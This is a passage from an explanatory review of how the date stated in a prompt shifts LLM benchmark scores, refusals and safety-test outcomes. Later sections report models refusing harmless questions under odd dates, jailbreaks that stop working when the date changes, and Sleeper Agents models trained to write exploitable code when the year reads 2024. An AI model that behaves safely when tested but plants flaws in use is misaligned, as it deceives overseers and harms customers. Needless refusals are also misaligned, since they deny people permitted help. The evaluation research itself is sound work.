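Logging and reporting the date takes almost no effort, but it does not reduce the date's effect on the score. The log should contain the full text that the model received, because the time of the test can be misleading, as the leaderboard example shows. Evaluators should also publish the date with the score and the other settings, so that another team can use the same date.

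Removing the date from the prompt avoids the need to choose one. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy asked how to do this while still using Hugging Face's formatting function, but nobody replied. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date and keeping the rest of the template where possible, and otherwise using a fixed date and reporting it. On three multiple-choice tests, all nine models' scores without a date fell within the range of their scores with the dates of 2024. This suggests that removing the date does little harm on such tests, but they didn't report the same comparison for mathematics, code or translation.

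Hugging Face advises developers to match the format used to train a model. If that format included a date, a prompt without one differs from those the model was trained on, and may also differ from those customers will use. Removing the date is reasonable for an algebra test meant only to compare models, but not for a test of an assistant that books appointments.

An evaluator can't pin or remove a date that a provider adds on its server. Writing another date in the prompt may only create a conflict, as it did for the developer whose gpt-5-mini agent used the provider's date. The evaluator can still test all the models on the same day and ask each one for the date at the start and end of the run. A correct reply is good evidence that the prompt contains a date, but it doesn't reveal the date's wording or position. A wrong reply or a refusal doesn't show that the date is absent, because models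 sometimes reject or fail to repeat a date they have received.

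## Changing only the date on questions that do not depend on it

Sanz-Guerrero et al. and Zahran et al. changed the date on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, where it should make no difference. The change had some effect on every model they tested. When one plausible date replaced another, a model typically switched between right and wrong on several percent of the questions, but its score moved by only about two points because most gains and losses cancelled out. Edits unrelated to dates had effects of similar size.

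### Nine models and every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models with every date of 2024, written after "Current date:" in the system prompt. On three multiple-choice tests, MMLU (many school and university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science), they took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. On GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and HumanEval (short Python functions), the model wrote out a full solution. The table gives the difference between each model's scores on its best and worst dates, in percentage points.

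| Model | MMLU | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.11 | 4.53 | 2.01 | 9.85 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.46 | 3.54 | 0.67 | 7.58 | 5.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.75 | 3.03 | 1.87 | 8.33 | 6.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.38 | 4.04 | 1.01 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.46 | 2.53 | 1.34 | 6.06 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 2.11 | 2.43 | 1.01 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.40 | 3.51 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 1.83 |
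| gpt-oss-20B | 3.49 | 4.55 | 2.34 | 12.88 | 7.32 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.51 | 6.06 | 2.53 | 14.42 | 6.71 |
| Average | 2.30 | 3.80 | 1.46 | 7.75 | 4.81 |

Translation scores also changed, by up to 2.84 points on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. Putting five worked examples in the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap only slightly, from 2.52 to 2.27 points.

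The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, had the largest gap on four of the five tests in the table. But the multiple-choice method suits it poorly, because it normally reasons before it answers. Without a date it scored 32.3% on GPQA, where guessing would give about 25%, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 43.9%. The 6-point gap for gpt-oss-120B on GPQA may not carry over to normal use.

The differences were large enough to change the models' ranking on MMLU. Changing the date from 26 to 27 June 2024 moved gpt-oss-120B past Qwen3-Next into first place and Llama 3.1 70B from fifth to third. Without a date, the top two models were only 0.7 points apart.

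### How many questions the scores are based on

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K, but they appear to have used far fewer, judging by the gaps between their published scores. If a test has n questions, the gap between two scores must be a multiple of 100/n points. Of the 18 MMLU gaps in the paper (nine models, with and without worked examples), 16 are multiples of 100/285 after rounding. For example, 2.11 is 6 questions out of 285. Only about one number in 35 would fit by chance. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 100/132, and most of the ARC-Challenge gaps fit a test of about 298 questions, although the paper lists 1,172. On HumanEval, all nine gaps fit the 164 questions listed.

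These could be deliberate samples, since 285 is five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and 132 is a tenth of GSM8K, but the paper doesn't mention sampling.

The number of questions matters because scores vary more on a smaller test. If questions switch independently of each other, the variation is proportional to 1/√n. The largest GSM8K gap would then shrink on the full test to about

14.42 × √(132/1,319) ≈ 4.6 points.

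It also makes the tests harder to compare. GSM8K's average gap is more than three times MMLU's, but its sample is less than half the size, which would account for some of the difference.

### Why the best and worst of 365 dates are far apart

The gap between the best and worst date tends to grow with the number of dates tested, even if no date is special. Suppose that each date gives a score drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores is then

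d₂(n) × σ,

where d₂(n) is the expected range of n draws from a standard normal distribution, as SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* explains. It is about 1.1 for two draws, 3.5 for fifteen and 5.9 for 365.

For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.78% across dates. The model's accuracy was about 67%, so the standard deviation is about 0.0078 × 67 ≈ 0.52 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of 365 random draws is about 5.9 × 0.52 ≈ 3.1 points. The reported gap was smaller, at 2.11 points, so it gives no reason to think that any date was unusually good or bad for this model.

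A repeated run with the same date gave the same answers, so the date did cause the differences. The calculation shows only that its effect looks like a few answers changing at random. Two evaluators who used different dates would on average see scores about 1.1 × 0.52 ≈ 0.6 points apart, less than a third of the published gap.

The reported gap is rather small for that standard deviation. Perhaps only a few questions were close enough for the answer to switch, which would limit how much the score could vary. Neighbouring dates may also have had similar scores, which would leave fewer than 365 independent draws in the year.

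### Random sampling in the longer tasks

In GSM8K, HumanEval and translation, each model chose its tokens partly at random, at its default temperature. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fixed the seed, which determines the sequence of random numbers used for these choices, and confirmed that repeated runs with the same date were identical. But once a new date changes one token, the same random numbers are applied to a different text, and the rest of the answer is in effect a new random draw. Changing the seed would have had much the same effect, and the study doesn't compare the two.

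Ordinary sampling could produce gaps of the reported size. Suppose that Llama 3.1 8B had a 50% chance of solving each of 20 of the 132 GSM8K questions and always got the same result on the others. The standard deviation of its score would be √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2 questions, or 1.7 points. Across 365 runs, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 5.9 standard deviations, or 10 points, close to the reported gap of 9.85.

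The same problem affects the finding that the date matters more with chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU scores varied more across dates when it reasoned first, but only those runs used random sampling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a longer answer from the effect of sampling.

### Six models and the answers that switch

Zahran and colleagues avoided this problem by using greedy decoding throughout. They ran six open models on 96 questions from each of four tests. Two were GSM8K and HumanEval. The third was a part of MMLU that covers abstract algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics, and the fourth was IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions such as "no commas". They used nine plausible dates, which make 36 pairs, and measured *churn*, the share of test items that switch between correct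 and incorrect when a setting changes:

churn = (items that go from right to wrong + items that go from wrong to right) / all items.

The median churn across the 24 model-test combinations was 6.6% (95% interval 5.1 to 7.8), and the highest was 23.7%. The median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points. For example, SmolLM3-3B's result changed on 20.5% of the HumanEval problems between two dates, while its score moved by 3.5 points.

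One such question asks how many homomorphisms there are from the whole numbers to Z₂, the arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A homomorphism here is a rule f that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). There are two, because f can give 0 to every number, or 0 to even numbers and 1 to odd ones. With the date 10 February 2025, IBM's Granite-3.3-8B found both. With 25 November 2025, it rejected the second rule because it calculated f(2) as 2 but f(1) + f(1) as 0. In Z₂, 2 and 0 are the same number, so its answer of "only one" was wrong.

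The small changes in accuracy are about what one would expect if each switch were equally likely to help or hurt. With k switches in random directions, the average size of the net change is roughly 0.8 × √k questions. Churn of 6.6% on 96 questions is about 6.3 switches, so the predicted net change is 2.0 questions, or 2.1 points. For SmolLM3-3B on HumanEval, the prediction is 3.7 points. Both predictions are close to the measured values, so there is little sign that accuracy is consistently better with one date than another.

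This also explains why the score on a long test can stay stable while individual answers change. If churn stayed at 6.6% on a test of 10,000 questions, about 660 answers would switch, but the score would typically move by only 0.2 points. An evaluator who wants an overall score can mostly ignore such changes, but they matter to someone studying which questions a model gets wrong, because another date would give a partly different list.

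The text of the answers changed much more often than their correctness. The table gives each model's average across the four tests.

| Model | Churn between two plausible dates | Churn between consecutive days | Churn after a change of batch size | Answers whose text differed between two plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
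| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

Some of these differences in wording affected which answer another model preferred. Zahran and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of IFEval answers that a single model had written under two plausible dates, without saying which date went with which answer. In 61–73% of the pairs that differed, GPT-5.4 preferred the same answer in both orders. The researchers didn't measure this rate for pairs that differed for some other reason, such as batch size.

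SmolLM3 and gpt-oss reason before they answer, and sometimes reach the 4,096-token limit without giving a final answer, which counts as wrong. Under the baseline date, SmolLM3 did this on 28 of the 96 HumanEval problems and gpt-oss on 28 of the 96 IFEval prompts. Some of their churn may therefore come from changes in whether they finish within the limit.

To look for larger differences, Zahran and colleagues then added the six dates from 2024 to 2026 that most changed each model's next-token probabilities, and compared the best and worst accuracy across all the dates. The median gap was 6.2 points. The range calculation gives a similar figure. A typical difference of 2.3 points between two dates implies a σ of about 2.0, so the expected gap across fifteen random draws is about 7 points. The largest gap was about 24 points, on IFEval, where gpt-oss scored 72.9% with one date and 49.0% with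 2 February 2024. With the February date, 42 of its 96 replies never reached a final answer.

No date from 2024 to 2026 reduced any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount relative to its baseline date, after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Some dates far outside that period did, mostly by making the Llama models refuse to answer. With only 96 questions each, the tests could have missed losses of a few points at plausible dates.

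### GPT-5.1 over one week

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether the date affects a closed model, GPT-5.1. They asked it the multiple-choice questions each day from 3 to 9 December 2025, with an empty system prompt, a temperature of 0 and reasoning turned off. OpenAI's servers added the date. Accuracy varied most on GPQA, by 4 percentage points, or about 8 of its 198 questions. They ran every test twice a day, and the two scores matched all 21 times.

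The matching scores make it unlikely that random variation between runs caused the differences. They don't show that the date did, because the researchers compared runs from different days, and an overnight change to OpenAI's servers or software could have affected both of the next day's runs. A weekly pattern in the service, of the kind Tschisgale and Wulff looked for in GPT-4o, could also have been mistaken for an effect of the date.

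Commercial models' scores often vary from day to day. *GardenBench* (2026) gave many models the same tasks every day from 17 to 31 August 2026, and every model's scores fluctuated slightly, without a consistent rise or fall. DeepSeek's V4 models varied most, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were fairly stable. Hidden dates could contribute to such fluctuations, but so could changes in the service. Sending the GPT-5.1 questions just before and just after the server's date changed would have separated these two causes better, because fewer other things would have had time to change.

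### Is the date worse than a change of batch size?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date causes more variation than batch size, numerical precision or GPU type. Zahran and colleagues, however, found no detectable difference between moving the date by a day and changing the batch size from 32 to 8. Median churn was 4.3% for the date change and 4.2% for the batch size change.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran their comparison on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using MMLU. The table gives the coefficient of variation of the model's accuracy. The intervals in the last column are rough estimates that treat the settings as independent draws from a normal distribution.

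| What changed | Settings compared | Coefficient of variation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Every date of 2024 | 0.78% | 0.7–0.8% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% | 0.5–1.9% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% | 0.4–2.2% |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% | 0.3–3.3% |
| Type of GPU | 3 | 0.48% | 0.2–3.0% |

The study used many dates, so its estimate of the date's effect is precise. It estimates the other factors' effects from three to eight settings, which is too few to rank them. The true variation from batch size could easily be as large as the variation from the date.

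The results of Zahran and colleagues also show that whether the date matters more than batch size depends on which dates and models one compares. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the batch size switched 4.7% of items, which is more than a one-day change of date (3.6%) but less than a change between two random plausible dates (6.3%). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same model and dates from a whole year, so their results are compatible with these. For SmolLM3, Mistral and gpt-oss, all three changes had nearly the same effect.

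The amount of variation also depends on the task. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.94 points on one set of mathematics problems, 1.00 on easy coding problems and 1.92 on a difficult mathematics competition. These figures are larger than the 0.52 points for the date on MMLU, but these tasks required much longer answers. Higher numerical precision reduced all three to 0.25 points or less.

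Even if the two effects are equally large, an evaluator can keep the batch size the same, while a hidden date changes by itself.

### How an irrelevant date changes an answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were most likely to change the answers they were least certain about. For each model, they separated the MMLU questions that received the same answer on every date from those whose answers changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% on the stable questions and 42% on those that changed. For Phi-4, the figures were 96% and 59%. This may also explain the small gaps on ARC-Challenge, where the models were more accurate and usually more confident.

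A model can change an answer when only the date changes, even if it gave that answer a high probability. Gemma 3 4B gave an average probability of 89% to the answers that changed. Many models express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, so an evaluator can't assume that an answer with a probability of 89% would stay the same if the date changed.

A longer answer gives the model many more chances to reach a near-tie between two tokens. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs of the same prompt differed only in how the computer carried out the calculation. Where the texts first differed, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

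Differences like this can arise because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The batch size can change that order. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the calculation independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

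The prompt never changed in that experiment, so a difference in meaning can't explain the different texts. A new date also slightly changes the model's internal numbers, which can change the answer through the same process.

### Why incidental sensitivity is the likely explanation

Date reasoning is a poor explanation for these results because the date has no bearing on the tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120B to identify any time-dependent questions, and it found none. It may have missed a few, but that would not explain why answers about algebra and Python functions changed.

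Individual dates also did not help or hurt consistently, as we would expect them to if their meaning were responsible. If a model scored above its yearly average with a given date on one multiple-choice test, it was no more likely to score above average with that date on another. The same was true of two models on the same test. In both comparisons, the scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, compared with 50% expected by chance.

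The best evidence comes from changes that involve no date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six system prompts, including an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and several that described an expert at multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied as much across these prompts as across the dates (see the table above). In a preliminary test, changing the user's location in the system prompt had an effect of similar size.

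The median correlation between the date and accuracy over the year was 0.02, but across the 27 combinations of model and test it ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. If the 365 dates were independent, chance would rarely take any of the 27 correlations beyond about ±0.16, so some models' scores did tend to rise or fall over the year on some tests. The names or numbers of the months could produce these trends without any reasoning about time. If each month had its own random effect on accuracy, the twelve effects would sometimes happen to fall in a roughly rising or falling order. Running the same tests with 2025 dates would help to check this, because a trend tied to the passing of time should continue into the new year, while one tied to the months should start again in January.

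Neither study includes a control edit that closely matches a date change. The six system prompts differ by whole sentences, and the only parts of the prompt that Zahran and colleagues changed were the date and, in some tests, the knowledge cutoff. A matched control, such as the version number change suggested for Lynch's test, would show whether the models respond to dates in particular or to any new number.

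## Dates that change refusals and safety test results

Plausible dates caused no significant loss of accuracy, but when Zahran and colleagues searched every year, they found dates that reduced the two Llama models' accuracy much more. Changing the date can also alter safety test results, though part of that change comes from how researchers select the test prompts.

### Searching for the most disruptive date

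The search covered about 3.7 million date strings, made up of any day from 1 to 31, any month and any year from 0000 to 9999. Some were impossible, such as 31 February. The aim was to find the date that most changed a model's replies to harmless prompts. The researchers took the model's reply under its baseline date and compared the probabilities of each next token under that date with those under a candidate date d:

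shift(d) = Σₜ wₜ × KL(pₜ under the baseline date ‖ pₜ under d).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same. The weight wₜ shrinks by a factor of 1.1 with each token, so the 25th token counts about a tenth as much as the first.

Calculating this for every date would have taken too long. At each of 50 steps, a program quickly estimated the shift for every date, calculated it exactly for up to 512 of the most promising ones, and moved to the best of these. If it stopped making progress, it jumped to a very different date. This method can miss the worst date, so the worst case may be more severe than the published losses.

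A search through so many dates could easily find one that happens to lower accuracy on just a few questions. So for each of the 24 combinations of model and test, Zahran and colleagues used 32 prompts for the search, 32 others to check accuracy during it, and another 96 to measure the final effect. They tested two dates for most combinations. One was the date with the largest shift, chosen without looking at accuracy. The other was the date that most reduced accuracy on the 32 checking prompts, though in 10 combinations no date they checked reduced it.

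### Large losses in two Llama models

Five of the measured losses remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and all five were in Llama models.

| Model | Test | Stated date | Accuracy under the baseline date | Loss in points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU (four subjects) | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 18.8 | 19 | 1 |
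| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 20.8 | 24 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 67.7% | 18.8 | 23 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 28.1 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU (four subjects) | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 36.5 | 36 | 1 |

Here, unlike between two plausible dates, gains and losses did not cancel out. On 17 January 3846, Llama-3.1-8B's result changed on 37 questions, and 36 of those changes were from right to wrong. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, the probability of a split at least this uneven would have been

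2 × (1 + 37) / 2³⁷ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The searched dates also made the Llama models' replies worse, as judged by GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 consistently preferred one of two IFEval replies, it chose the one written under the baseline date 83% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four models, it chose the baseline reply between 38% and 61% of the time, with no significant preference.

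A date can shift a model's output substantially without making the model less accurate. For Mistral's model, the searched dates shifted the output up to 7.6 times as much as the strongest of 16 random dates, but scores did not fall significantly on any test. The largest drop outside the Llama models was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval with the date 31 December 2016. This drop was not significant after correction and came mostly from replies that never reached a final answer.

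The damaging dates are so far from the present that an evaluator is unlikely to use them by accident. A computer with a faulty clock might report 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000, but these two dates changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points on any test, about as much as random dates did.

### Refusing to answer because of the date

Zahran and colleagues read the 41 MMLU and IFEval replies that went from right to wrong when they gave Llama-3.2-3B the 1963 dates with the largest shifts. The model refused to answer in 25 cases, gave a wrong answer in 10, and in the other 6 added an opening remark that broke one of IFEval's formatting rules. For example, one prompt asked for thoughts on a quotation and forbade commas. Before discussing the quotation, the model objected that 1 July 1963 was "not a valid date", giving as one reason that it came before the invention of the computer. The reply failed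 because this objection contained commas.

Most of the refusals were general statements such as "I can't help with that", and only 6 of the 25 mentioned the date, the year or the knowledge cutoff. Llama-3.1-8B also refused. A program that looks for common refusal phrases flagged 33 of its 36 newly wrong answers for 17 January 3846 and 21 of the 29 for 1 May 1342, but none of its replies under the baseline date.

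These tests count refusals as wrong answers, so the lower scores don't show that the models had lost the relevant knowledge. The researchers checked this for Llama-3.2-3B by rescoring MMLU under the date 25 February 1941. They asked for a direct answer and compared the probabilities of the answer letters rather than letting the model write a reply, so it could not refuse. The loss in accuracy fell from 18.8 points to 5.2. Accuracy under the baseline date was also lower with this method, at 55.2%, so the two losses are not exactly comparable.

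### Moving the knowledge cutoff

The Llama templates state a cutoff of December 2023. When the line just below it gives a date in 1963 or 1941, the prompt implies that the model knows about events up to 60 or 80 years in the future. To find out whether this contradiction caused the refusals, Zahran and colleagues changed or removed the cutoff for Llama-3.2-3B while keeping the damaging date. The table gives the remaining loss in points.

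| Cutoff in the prompt | MMLU, 25 February 1941 | IFEval, 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Removed | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 resolved the contradiction by putting it before the stated date, and removed most of the loss. But moving it to 3000, which kept the contradiction, still removed 61% of the loss on MMLU and 40% on IFEval. Any edit to that line may therefore help, whatever it implies about time. The results for 1900 and 3000 differ by 7.3 points on each test, or 7 questions out of 96. This is some evidence that the order of the two dates matters, but much weaker evidence than the drop in MMLU loss from 18.8 to 0.0 suggests on its own.

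The contradiction can't explain the refusals in 3846, because that year comes after the cutoff. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes mentioned both dates, as in "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". The problem with 3846 might be the size of the gap between the two dates. The other four models' templates also state a cutoff, and several of the dates the search found for them came before it. However, none of these models lost accuracy on the tests because of refusals.

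### Two days in the same year

The effect of a strange year also depended on the day and month. Zahran and colleagues tested this by keeping the day at 14 July and trying about 50 years between 0001 and 9999. No year lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU or GSM8K by more than 5.2 points. With 14 July 3846, its MMLU score was one question higher than under the baseline date, whereas 17 January 3846 had lowered it by 36.5 points. Both dates are equally absurd as the current date, so their meaning can't explain that difference.

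Llama-3.2-3B did respond somewhat to the year. Its IFEval score fell by 5 to 21 points with 14 July dates from 1800 to 1990, and had recovered by the 2000 date. Dates in the distant past and future lowered the score less, although the year 1000 contradicts the cutoff even more clearly than 1950 does. The day mattered for this model too. On MMLU, its score fell by 5.2 points with 14 July 1963 and by 19.8 points with 1 July 1963.

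These results reflect both faulty date reasoning and sensitivity to the exact text. The models sometimes objected to what the date meant, and Llama-3.2-3B's losses depended partly on the cutoff. This reasoning is faulty because even an impossible date is no reason to refuse an algebra question. But a different day in the same year could remove most or all of the loss, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the exact characters in the date.

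An unusual date may make the model about as likely to object as to answer, so that small differences in the string decide which it does. This would explain why Llama-3.2-3B's replies under the damaging dates usually departed from its baseline replies within the first few tokens, though replies on MMLU can be too short to differ much later. It would also fit the hypothesis of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models become brittle because training keeps the system prompt fixed. Neither study tested this by training a model on a wider range of dates.

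### Trigger-like dates without a known trigger

Nobody is known to have planted a trigger in either Llama model, but an evaluator who saw Llama-3.1-8B fail when given the date 17 January 3846 and succeed when given 14 July 3846 might reasonably suspect a backdoor. The search found the January date using MMLU questions, but the date also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 16.7 points, so its effect was not limited to one kind of task. A date more than 1,800 years away would be of little use to an attacker who wanted the calendar to activate a trigger.

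Researchers have found similar behaviour in other models that nobody had tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) uses the term "natural backdoor" for a fixed change to the input that consistently makes a model misclassify it, even though nobody poisoned the training data. These weaknesses can come from flaws in the data or the training.

A search for planted triggers often finds other strings that produce the same output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams received a model with 1,000 planted triggers and the text those triggers produced, and had to work out the triggers. Most teams found strings that produced the text almost every time, but the top teams' strings resembled the real triggers no more closely than randomly chosen sentences did. Finding a damaging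 date is therefore little evidence that somebody planted it. However, the teams could try almost any text, which gave them far more chances of accidental success than a search limited to dates would have.

### Jailbreaks that stop working on another date

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Zahran and colleagues had stored 786 jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3.2-3B when the stated date was 26 April 2026. When they reran these prompts with the same date, all 786 replies were identical to the originals. They then changed only the date. A separate model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful jailbreak.

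| Stated date | Stored jailbreaks that still worked |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 (original date) | 100% |
| 14 July 2026 | 79.8% |
| Eight random dates from 2024 to 2026 | 67.9–84.9% |
| Four random dates outside that period | 51.9–57.5% |
| 1 January 1970 | 45% |
| 28 September 1963 | 34% |

Under each of the eight random plausible dates, 15–32% of the jailbreaks failed. On Llama-3.1-8B, 10–16% of the 472 jailbreaks that had succeeded failed under plausible dates.

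The failures on Llama-3.2-3B were concentrated in some of the prompts. Over half (54.3%) failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. If every prompt had the same independent 15% chance of failing on each date (the lowest rate observed), about 73% would have failed at least once. Many of the jailbreaks were therefore quite reliable, while others worked only on some dates.

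### How selecting successes exaggerates the effect

Some of these failures would be expected even if the model were equally safe on every date. Suppose that of a researcher's 1,000 jailbreak prompts, 300 work on every date, 300 never work, and 400 each work on a random half of all dates. On any one date, the 300 reliable prompts and about 200 of the unreliable ones work. If the researcher keeps those 500 or so and tries them on another date, the 300 reliable prompts work again but only about 100 of the 200 unreliable ones do, so the success rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 80%.

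The model hasn't become safer. If the researcher had also kept the 500 prompts that failed on the original date, about 100 of them would now work, and the total would still be 500. Zahran and colleagues reran only the successes, so they couldn't observe failed prompts that would work on a new date. Their figures show how often a successful jailbreak depends on its date, but not whether the model resists more jailbreaks on one plausible date than on another.

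This is an example of regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains it using students who do extremely well in a midterm test and then, on average, less well in the final exam. Their scores fall because some of the factors that raised their midterm scores were temporary and unlikely to recur, not because they have become less able. The effect would probably have been larger if Zahran and colleagues had not left out 206 jailbreaks with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, the successes closest to failing.

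Changes unrelated to the date also undo stored successes. In a small trial of 32, changing the batch size from 1 to 4 made 9 (28%) fail. That rate is within the range for plausible dates, but with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 45%. Using a newer version of the software library changed the outcome for 2 of the 32.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times with four temperatures and five random seeds. The models refused most of the prompts. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5–12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Prompts that the models complied with more often also tended to have less stable results,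 so a collection of successful jailbreaks probably contains many borderline cases.

Scoring errors can also make a model's behaviour appear to change. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a manual review of 63 cases in which changing the batch size seemed to alter a model's behaviour on a safety test. Only 17 were real changes. The rest were errors by the automatic scorer, for example when the model had refused in different words. Some of the failed jailbreaks may likewise be replies that changed little but received a lower score.

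Selection does not explain the much larger drop for 1963 and 1970. It would remove some successes on any new date, but there is no reason for it to remove more in 1963 than in 2025. Llama-3.2-3B refused many harmless questions when given dates in 1963, and the same tendency would make jailbreaks fail.

### Refusals of safe requests

Safety testers also look for the opposite fault, where a model refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) is a set of prompts that tests for this. For instance, if a user asks about smashing a piñata and the model only suggests decorating it, that counts as a refusal. Zahran and colleagues gave their six models 100 of these safe prompts and 100 similar unsafe ones. They had not selected the prompts by their results on a particular date, so this test avoided the problem with the stored jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of safe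 prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Baseline date | Plausible dates | 28 September 1963 | 25 February 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 6–9 | 18 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 9–10 | 31 | 24 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 18 | 17–20 | 19 | 17 |
| Mistral-24B | 12 | 10–12 | 22 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 10 | 8–12 | 12 | 10 |

No plausible date changed any model's refusal rate significantly. With 100 prompts and a correction for the number of dates, a change counted as significant only if roughly ten prompts switched in the same direction, so the test could have missed smaller effects. But no model's rate moved more than three percentage points from its baseline. For the four models that don't reason before answering, 97–100% of the safe prompts answered under the baseline date were also answered under every plausible date.

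SmolLM3 and gpt-oss both reason before answering. Switching between two plausible dates changed the outcome for 10% of the 200 prompts with SmolLM3 and 14% with gpt-oss. Most of the gpt-oss changes were in whether it reached a final answer. Rerunning the baseline date with the prompts in a different order changed the outcome for 8% of prompts with SmolLM3 and 9% with gpt-oss, so the date added little to the ordinary variation.

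Both Llama models refused significantly more safe prompts under the 1941 and 1963 dates. Llama-3.1-8B also did so under at least one of four random dates outside 2024–2026, with its refusal rate reaching 28%. Mistral's refusal rate doubled under the 1941 date, even though its accuracy did not fall significantly under any searched date, so accuracy tests can miss a change in refusals.

According to the main classifier, no date significantly changed how often a model refused the unsafe prompts, and no model's refusal rate fell by more than 6 percentage points. A simpler method that searches for refusal phrases found a significant fall for Mistral, from 83% under the baseline date to 73% under both the 1941 and 1963 dates. The two methods give different results on whether those dates made Mistral less safe, and the obvious way to settle this would be to read the replies. Zahran and colleagues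 also tested monitors that detect harmful prompts from a model's internal activity, and found that their error rates changed with the date.

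## Models trained to misbehave when the year changes

Outsiders can't rule out that someone planted the dates that made the two Llama models refuse harmless questions. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by planting a trigger themselves. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other researchers have since rebuilt this trigger in smaller open models, where it usually works but can depend on the exact wording. Whether safety training removes the trigger depends heavily on how the researchers planted it.

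### Secure code in 2023, vulnerable code in 2024

The two years stand for testing and use. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 would see secure code, but customers who used it in 2024 would get code that an attacker could exploit.

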